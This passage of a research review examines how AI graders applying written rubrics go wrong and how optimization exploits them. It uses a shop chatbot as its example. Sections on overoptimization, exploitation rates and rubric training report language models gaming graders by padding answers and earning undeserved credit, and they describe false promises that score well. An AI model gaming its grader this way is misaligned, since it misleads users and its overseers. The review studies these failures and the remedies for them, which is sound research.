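More detail in the prompt hardly changed the graders' accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it changed the kind of mistakes they made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. This difference matters if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

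Changing the grader can also change how strict the scoring is. *Autorubric*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, compared Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 75% of their disagreements, Gemini passed what Claude failed. The two graders agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) separates the content of a rubric from its presentation, the scoring formula and the grader model, and finds that content has the most influence on strictness. This is compatible with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's result, because they varied the instructions for a fixed task. The owner's requirements probably matter most, but once she has set them, changing the grader may change more verdicts than explaining the requirements at greater length.

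General advice about grader prompts doesn't work equally well for every model. When Peng and colleagues told graders to pass a response only if it explicitly and completely met the criterion, balanced accuracy on coding rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. Putting four or five criteria into one call reduced accuracy on coding for every grader they tried, often by more than ten points, but the effect on research reports was small and mixed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on the same response and criterion can change with the other criteria in the call. The owner's four criteria and short replies are probably less vulnerable to this than long coding records.

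### Will better graders solve the problem?

Some mistakes should become rarer as models improve. While preparing an experiment, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a criterion that fails a medical chatbot's reply if it asks the user for more information. The wording was clear, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, correctly explained that one reply asked for more information and should fail, but it then marked the criterion as met.

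*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reasoning can help with this kind of error. Graders were given a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. They could choose a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, they had to answer that the result was undetermined. Without reasoning, six open models broke this rule in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In a related test, three models with reasoning on broke it twice in 9,720 judgments.

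When the rubric left out a priority, the grader could not work it out by reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, compared pairs of responses in 400 conflicts. When the prompt included the priority rule, the model followed it in all 400. When the prompt did not specify how to handle trade-offs, the model chose a winner in 176, although it had identified an advantage in each response in all of those cases. In 119 of the 176, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required answer format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole change.

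A clear rule for combining criteria doesn't settle what each criterion means. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of responses for which four people agreed exactly on which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. In each pair, both responses had some advantage, so the correct result under the rule was "undetermined". GPT-6.1-sol nevertheless chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It applied the rule correctly every time, but to its own assessments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which differed from the people's.

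A simple formula shows how this limits a better grader. Let $s$ be the share of replies for which the text settles the verdict, $a$ the grader's accuracy on those replies, and $u$ how often it happens to agree with the owner on the rest. Its overall agreement with her is

$$sa + (1-s)u.$$

If $s$ is 0.8, $a$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.5, she and the grader agree on 82% of replies. A grader that never misread a clear criterion would raise this to 90%. To go further, it would have to guess her intentions better, or she would have to write them down. Better models may well guess better, as the Decider's result on the essays suggests, but Rao and Callison-Burch found no general improvement of this kind. When they used more expensive models or more reasoning effort, the ordinary graders still repeated about 95% to 97% of Jev's most confident errors.

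Repeating the grading has a similar limit, because a majority vote removes chance errors but makes a consistent misreading look more certain. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge the coding items nine times. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of the items, and the majority vote on those was almost always right. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, and the majority of nine votes was never right.

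Agreement between different graders can also be misleading. In their main experiment, Han and Kim had an AI editor rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The editor had no information about how the human experts interpreted the rubric, so it could have led the graders to agree on a different interpretation.

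Disagreement between verdicts can still show a deployer which cases to look at. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to human reviewers if the verdicts differ. A similar check might flag the reply that refers the kettle's owner to the repair service. It would be less likely to reveal that a standard is missing from every paraphrase, such as how much warmth a restaurant kitchen expects from its supplier.

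## What optimization does to a faulty criterion

A faulty criterion may do little harm while the shop owner only reads the scores. It does more once a system searches for replies that score well. Suppose a customer's kettle fails after the refund period, 5% of the chatbot's replies falsely promise a free replacement, and only those replies earn full marks. If the system writes $n$ replies and sends the one with the highest score, the chance of sending a false promise is

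$$1-(1-0.05)^n.$$

Now suppose the owner adds the criterion against false promises. A false promise that the grader catches then ranks below an honest refusal, but the grader still misses one in ten, and those keep the highest score.

| Chance of sending a false promise | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 5% | 10% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| With the added criterion | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 27% |

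With the added criterion, choosing between two replies removes most false promises, but choosing among 64 brings them back, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of the few replies the grader misjudges.

The calculation assumes that replies are independent and that no honest reply earns full marks. If 15% of replies were honest and earned full marks under the original rubric, and the system broke ties at random, it would send a false promise at most a quarter of the time, however many replies it wrote.

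### When the score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about omissions. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but an AI system optimizes a score that depends on only some of them. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute.

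If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the system could reduce it further to raise the score.

Optimizing an incomplete score isn't always disastrous, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever method the system uses. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

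Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the score includes only revenue and engagement, optimization may first raise those two to 5 and lower the others to 5, which gives the highest possible total of 20. But the score can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

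The theorem's assumptions only partly fit the shop owner's case. In the theorem, more of a scored attribute always earns a higher score, whereas the owner's yes-or-no criteria add no more points once a reply meets them. A chatbot that can honestly earn 10 out of 10 therefore can't raise its score with a false promise. The theorem also concerns unlimited optimization, so it doesn't predict how much damage a short training run would do.

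Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a person could avoid the loss by repeatedly updating the score to cover what matters most at the time. This is guaranteed to work only if the system changes things slowly and sacrifices an omitted attribute only to improve a scored one. Without the second condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

### How true quality rises and then falls

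In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two responses people prefer and use no written criteria. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of its choices. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their responses.

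The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For choosing the best of $n$ responses and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

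Random errors alone would not normally produce such a fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of a response with score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

which always increases with the score. Errors of this kind waste some of the optimization but don't reverse it. The shop owner therefore has less to fear from a slightly erratic grader than from one that consistently rewards a certain kind of bad reply.

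*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much optimization a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain, by its analysis, grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization adds risk without much benefit. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about a tenth. The owner can't use this formula to decide when to stop optimizing, because her rubric wasn't learned from comparisons.

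Written criteria can produce the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to separate test questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%.

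### How much of the gain comes from grader errors

A falling curve doesn't show whether the grader or the rubric is at fault. To study grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They checked whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected those verdicts under the same rubric.

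The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited points that all three reject. Let $N_i$ be 1 if the training grader newly credits criterion $i$, and $J_i$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}.$$

If a model newly earns 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
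|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly credited points were undeserved. That share may have risen partly because genuine improvements ran out, so mistakes made up more of the new credit. But the model also got worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

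Larger models had the same problem. With the weak grader, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types, with GPT models describing and classifying each case.

| What the grader did wrong | Share | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Credited a criterion with several parts when the reply met only some | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the return address and who pays the postage, and the reply gives only the address |
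| Treated something unstated as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the 30-day limit, and the reply says only "you're still in time" |
| Accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the shop's refund policy, and the reply describes the manufacturer's warranty |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Atomic criteria should remove many opportunities for the first type of error, although the researchers did not test this.

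In ordinary training, several grader biases may operate at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore build known biases into a grader. They can then identify when a model starts to exploit those biases and test tools for detecting the exploitation.

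### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

A strong grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader against the original model. The three panel graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

| Average rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
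|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and included more false claims. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, so the shop owner's rubric could easily have the same imbalance.

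Graders working without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which may have made the reversal larger. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it isn't neutral between the two models. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

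### How easy criteria pay for a failed critical one

Under a weighted sum, a reply can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. Take the customer who wants a refund for his 45-day-old kettle. One reply correctly explains that the refund period has ended and tells him how to get the kettle repaired, but it is curt and 130 words long. Another is polite and short, but promises a refund the policy doesn't allow. If the grader thinks both solve his problem, each scores 6 out of 10. The first gets 4 points for the policy and 2 for solving the problem, and the second gets 2 each for solving the problem, politeness and brevity.

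A model trained on these scores has no reason to prefer the correct reply. If it meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Meeting a criterion earns a fixed number of points, no matter how hard it is to meet or what else the reply gets wrong. Training will therefore tend to improve replies on whichever criteria are easiest to meet relative to their weight.

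*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how optimization changed medical advice from Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and appropriateness with separate criteria from practicing physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training grader, applied both sets of criteria. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," one trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

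The researchers also found the incentive without training a model, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and regrading them with the training rubrics. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording the answer changed it.

Longer answers were not the main cause. When the researchers halved the limit on response length during training, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, probably because the rubrics had about 30 criteria and the easy ones together still contributed many points.

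### Making criteria hold together

Protocol-level rubrics, the remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, change how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model turns each checklist into a shorter rubric:

1. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or recommending tests.
2. It rewrites each group as one description of what a good answer achieves.
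3. It ends the description with a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
4. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

During training, the grader returns one verdict per group, and an answer earns the group's points only if it meets every requirement and avoids the failure.

The owner could put the refund policy and solving the problem in one group worth 6 points, and politeness and brevity in another worth 4.

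| Reply | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and helpful, but curt and 130 words long | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Polite and short, but invents a refund | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| States the policy politely and briefly, but doesn't solve the problem | 8/10 | 4/10 |

Grouping makes a criterion's value depend on the rest of its group. If the chatbot solves the problem only 10% of the time, raising its accuracy on refunds by 10 percentage points adds 0.4 expected points under the weighted sum but only 0.06 under grouping. This assumes that solving the problem and being accurate are independent. Under grouping, accuracy becomes much more valuable once the chatbot usually solves the problem.

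The researchers compared several ways of scoring medical answers, mostly averaging three training runs for each.

| Qwen3-4B trained with | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
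| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric plus a criterion for appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training with a weighted sum lowered the model's score by 28.1 points, and protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of them. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered most of those 10.8 points, so how criteria are combined matters. But the model still ended far below where it started. Rubric points still add up across groups, so an answer can score higher by adding material for another group.

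An all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary. In medicine, a single score for the whole checklist worked about as well, and so did partial credit within each group. For an owner with four criteria, the single score would be the easiest version to try. She couldn't tell from it what went wrong, but she could still collect separate verdicts for her own use.

Merging everything into one all-or-nothing group has a different drawback. In the medical runs, each batch contained answers to the same question, and in about two thirds of the batches every answer got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

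The danger for a shop may be smaller than these results suggest. On a common set of criteria for four kinds of task, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In dialogue, two graders without a rubric still preferred the trained model. Customer service is probably more like dialogue than medical advice, although a single wrong promise about money can still be costly.

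### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria and their weights alone but removes some of them from the score at each training step:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt.
2. The system randomly drops a fixed share of that prompt's criteria, such as 30% or 50%, but keeps at least three.
3. It scores all 16 answers on the remaining criteria, so they stay comparable.
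4. The next step uses a new random selection, while evaluation always uses the full rubric.

A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every medical answer with a tidy summary, then earns points only when that criterion is selected, while a broadly better answer should score well on most selections. The researchers offer this as a likely explanation but have not established it.

The scores below are Claude Sonnet 4.6's, averaged late in training, between steps 400 and 600. For Qwen3-8B, dropping half the criteria raised the medical score from 28.2% to 30.1% and the science score from 50.4% to 57.4%. Smaller models mostly benefited too, though the best share to drop varied. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers did worse still, at 27.0%.

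Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If "is polite" and "is courteous" each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout uses a text-similarity measure to find such duplicates and drops them together. It added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in every combination of subject and model size.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and barely changed the best score reached during training. Without dropout, the medical run peaked at 31.2%, above its late average with dropout, and the science run peaked at 67.5%, far above its late average with dropout. Stopping at the right moment would have worked better than dropout alone, but the training grader's rising score doesn't show when that is, so someone has to check quality independently. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

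Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside grader. They showed a model the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a shop owner using a commercial service might not have.

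Dropout also suits long rubrics better than short ones like hers. The training rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria, while hers has four. With a minimum of three, the system would drop one criterion at a time, so it would ignore the refund policy on a quarter of the steps. On those steps, the reply that invents a refund would score 6 out of 6, and the correct but curt one would score 2 out of 6.

### Why these methods can't supply a missing requirement

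A stronger grader can reduce undeserved credit, grouping can stop easy criteria from hiding a critical failure, and dropout can weaken a trick that exploits one criterion, but none of them can give a model information about what the shop offers.

On the owner's four criteria, the false promise of a free replacement and the honest refusal get the same verdicts, except that the grader believes only the false promise solves the problem. Write $v_i(A)$ and $v_i(B)$ for the verdicts on the false promise and the honest refusal. On every criterion,

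$$v_i(A) \ge v_i(B).$$

Any formula that never takes points away for meeting a criterion must then score the false promise at least as high as the honest refusal. This remains true if the owner changes the weights, groups the criteria or drops some of them.

A failure clause could reverse the result, but only because it adds a requirement. The model writing the clause would still need the owner's list of what the shop offers. In the medical experiment, the model that wrote the clauses could draw on general medical knowledge, and removing most of them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points.

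The added criterion in that experiment is closer to what the owner needs. It required answers to address the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking, and adding it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum. The test was favorable because the criterion covered nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The owner would first have to discover what was missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric before training as a complement to methods that act during training.

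### Selection, training and prompt optimization

Choosing the best of several replies can only select something the chatbot already writes. If the chatbot makes a certain false promise once in 10,000 replies, choosing the best of 64 replies will send that promise at most 0.64% of the time. The effect also ends when the owner turns the selection off.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare reply common, because rewarding a reply makes similar ones more likely in later steps. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. A fault that appeared once in 10,000 answers would appear about 15 times even if training never made it more common.

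Developers can limit how far training exploits a faulty criterion by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. In an idealized case, training multiplies the odds of a reply by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is its score advantage over the alternatives and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If one in 10,000 replies initially makes a false promise, and those replies score 0.2 higher than the others, a penalty strength of 0.04 lets them grow to about 1.5% of replies. At a strength of 0.01, they would take over almost completely, though real training may stop well before then.

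A strong penalty also limits what the model learns. In the medical experiment, a penalty of 0.04 kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4. Gao and colleagues similarly found that their penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always do more harm than selection for the same gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it moved the model much further from the original than selection did, but the two methods looked more alike at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the gold score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a result more favorable to selection, in which training a model to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. However, the answers came with the dataset, so their quality may explain more of the gain than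 the selection did.

There is less direct evidence about prompt optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's criteria in the untrained model's prompt, and the panel scored its answers at 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning with the weak grader and answered without seeing the criteria, it never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. This suggests that a prompt can strongly steer a model toward meeting a rubric without any training. But these criteria often contained the facts that a good answer needed, whereas "solves the customer's problem" gives the chatbot no facts to use. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were better overall.

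An optimized prompt has the advantage that the owner can read it. If the optimizer adds "offer a free replacement when a refund is not possible," she may notice the mistake and delete the line. After reinforcement learning, she would have to find the same habit in the chatbot's replies.

When an agent revises its work until a grader approves it, the grader both selects which attempt passes and provides feedback for the next one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of making a false promise, and only a false promise could pass, the twenty revisions that Anthropic's tool allows would produce one 64% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because the grader's feedback after each honest refusal would be that the customer's problem remains unsolved.

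## Questions that draw out missing requirements

Somebody has to find out from the owner what the shop offers, because stronger graders and better scoring formulas can't supply that information. This can start before the chatbot writes its first reply.

### Warnings, targets and categories

Bond, Carlson and Keeney had found that students omitted about half of their objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), they studied why and tested ways to recover the missing ones. They first asked 94 students to list what mattered in choosing a poster, then showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had considered too narrow a range of things, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

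The researchers found the same narrowness in their earlier data on choosing a business school. They sorted the objectives into four groups of related ones. In the group where each student did best, students listed 2.60 objectives on average, compared with 1.84 if their omissions had been spread evenly. In the group where each did worst, they listed 0.58, compared with 1.36. Chance would produce some of this gap, because the researchers picked each student's best and worst groups after seeing the lists. Still, the shop owner's criteria fit the pattern, since all four describe the reply and none covers what the shop must do afterwards.

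The largest of the three experiments tested what to say to someone who thinks their list is finished. Bond and colleagues asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for choosing an internship, and the students listed 6.39 on average. Each student then tried again with one of six instructions. One group only reviewed their lists. The others first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

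| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any under four category names | 3.56 | 81.4% |

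The warning made most of the difference. Without it, only six students added anything. People who believe they have finished have no reason to keep looking, which may also explain why a week of reflection helped so little in the earlier internship study.

Setting a target number of objectives also helped, but each further objective the researchers requested brought in only about 0.3 more. Students rated the added objectives almost as important as those they had listed at first (7.23 versus 7.28 out of 9).

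These figures may include items that repeated or subdivided earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, twenty doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added 4.5 items on average, which covered 2.9 new objectives on the researchers' master list. If the same ratio held for the internships, the target of nine produced about three new objectives per student instead of five.

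The headings had mixed results. The doctoral students' 2.9 new objectives added about 30% to what they had first recalled, but they still missed about nine others, and much of the gain might have come from the second attempt alone. In the remaining experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school only once. Those given headings wrote 12.7 items and those given a blank page wrote 9.2, but both groups missed 7.9 objectives on average. The headings seem to have led students to describe the same wants in more detail. In the internship experiment, adding headings to the warning brought no statistically reliable benefit.

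A third group in the business school experiment did worse after seeing four sample objectives, including "school ranking" and "faculty reputation". They missed 10.8 objectives on average. Seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall, an effect memory researchers call part-list cueing. Samples such as AWS's "PROFESSIONAL" and "CONCISE" could easily keep a deployer focused on style.

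### Interviews compared with other methods

Unlike a form, an interviewer can follow up on an answer. Requirements researchers have compared interviews with several alternatives. In card sorting, people group cards that name things in their field. In protocol analysis, they think aloud while working through a task. In laddering, the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from the person's answers.

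Interviews, especially structured ones in which the analyst follows a plan, did well in these comparisons. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, found that card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) draws on 30 studies of 43 techniques. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, added 13 studies and still ranked interviews first. Laddering ranked slightly lower and gathered fuller information than sorting, but analysts found it harder to apply than interviews.

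The reviews don't show how large the advantage is. Few studies repeated the same experiment, and many left out basic statistics, so the reviewers mostly counted how many studies favored each technique. They sometimes had to group similar techniques together to have any results to count.

Students play the analyst in some of these experiments, as they did in the role-played interviews that Ferrari's team reviewed. This may not distort the ranking much, because Davis and colleagues found that the analyst's experience didn't appear to matter. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues likewise note in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* that earlier studies contradict the common belief that experienced analysts are more effective.

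The inexperience of the person answering the questions could matter more. In nearly all the studies that Dieste and colleagues combined, the people answering knew their field well. Studies with less experienced people tended to find no difference between techniques, perhaps because those people had less knowledge to uncover. The shop owner is closer to the experienced group, so a good interview should help her more than an experiment on novices would suggest.

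The choice of questions also affects how many requirements people give. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) compared three sets of prompts in an experiment with software users. Prompts based on a theory of how people work out requirements drew out more requirements than either the familiar who, what, when, where, how and why questions or questions based on a model of how people organize knowledge.

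Some knowledge may not come out in any interview. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo argue in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection* that analysts rely too heavily on open interviews, and they cite the view that watching people work reveals details that are hard to capture by asking. Someone helping the owner could therefore sit beside her for an hour while she answers real customers.

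### Questions from a language model

The owner probably won't hire an analyst, but a language model can interview her. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people, and called the method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes, basing each question on the earlier answers. The researchers tested three types of question separately.

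| Type of question | Example from the study | Possible version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up case | Would you read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"? | A customer wants a refund after 31 days. Should the chatbot agree? |
| Yes or no | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? | May the chatbot offer discounts? |
| Open | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why? | What do you do when a customer is angry? |

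The tasks were to work out which online articles a person would want to read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was ethical, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups judged existing articles, either chosen at random or picked to cover varied topics.

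GPT-4 then received everything a person had said and predicted their answers to new cases. This is close to an AI grader's job, since the model had to apply a person's standard to something they had not yet judged. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, when it gave an 80% chance that someone would accept an email address, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't.

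Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, although the experiment was too small to confirm this for the moral task. In the article task, GPT-4's questions, particularly the open ones, also led to better predictions than having people judge existing articles. Participants generally found judging cases or answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

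Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, so the ranking of the question types is uncertain. The way participants' written paragraphs failed also gives some support for asking about concrete situations. In the email task, these paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This could be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The owner could similarly write "never refund after 30 days" and remember her exception for faulty wiring only when someone describes a kettle that gave a customer a shock.

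Li and colleagues express the goal of any such method as keeping this sum small:

$$\alpha\,C(s) + \beta\,A(f,\hat f(s)).$$

Here $s$ is everything the person has told the model, and $C$ is the time and effort this took them. $A$ is the disagreement between the person's own judgments $f$ and the model's predictions $\hat f(s)$, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each part. Because the owner answers each question only once, but a disagreement can affect every reply the grader scores, she should accept more questions than someone who only wants better reading suggestions.

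GATE differs from rubric writing in that GPT-4 made its predictions from the whole conversation, including every example and hesitation, whereas the owner would have to condense her answers into a few criteria. She could attach the conversation to the rubric, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't optimize anything against the predictions. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may well ask better questions.

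In a separate test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. The simulation resembled real participants in the article and email tasks but not in the moral one. A simulated shop owner would also be a poor test of whether questions help people remember their preferences, because hers would already be written in the model's instructions.

### Training people to notice omissions

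Another approach is to teach the owner to ask herself better questions. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on this with 30 people who had little or no background in language technology. Participants saw examples of a finished program, such as a customized game of tic-tac-toe or a travel adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it.

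Half of the participants then spent 40 minutes practising only how to state requirements. A chatbot compared what they wrote with a list by experts and hinted at the most serious fault. If someone forgot to mention the title above a Tetris board, it might ask what was on top of the board. For the game, the system also interpreted vague requirements literally, so "Use keys to move pieces" could produce a Tetris game whose pieces moved upward. The other half watched a 20-minute tutorial on prompt writing and practised with ChatGPT.

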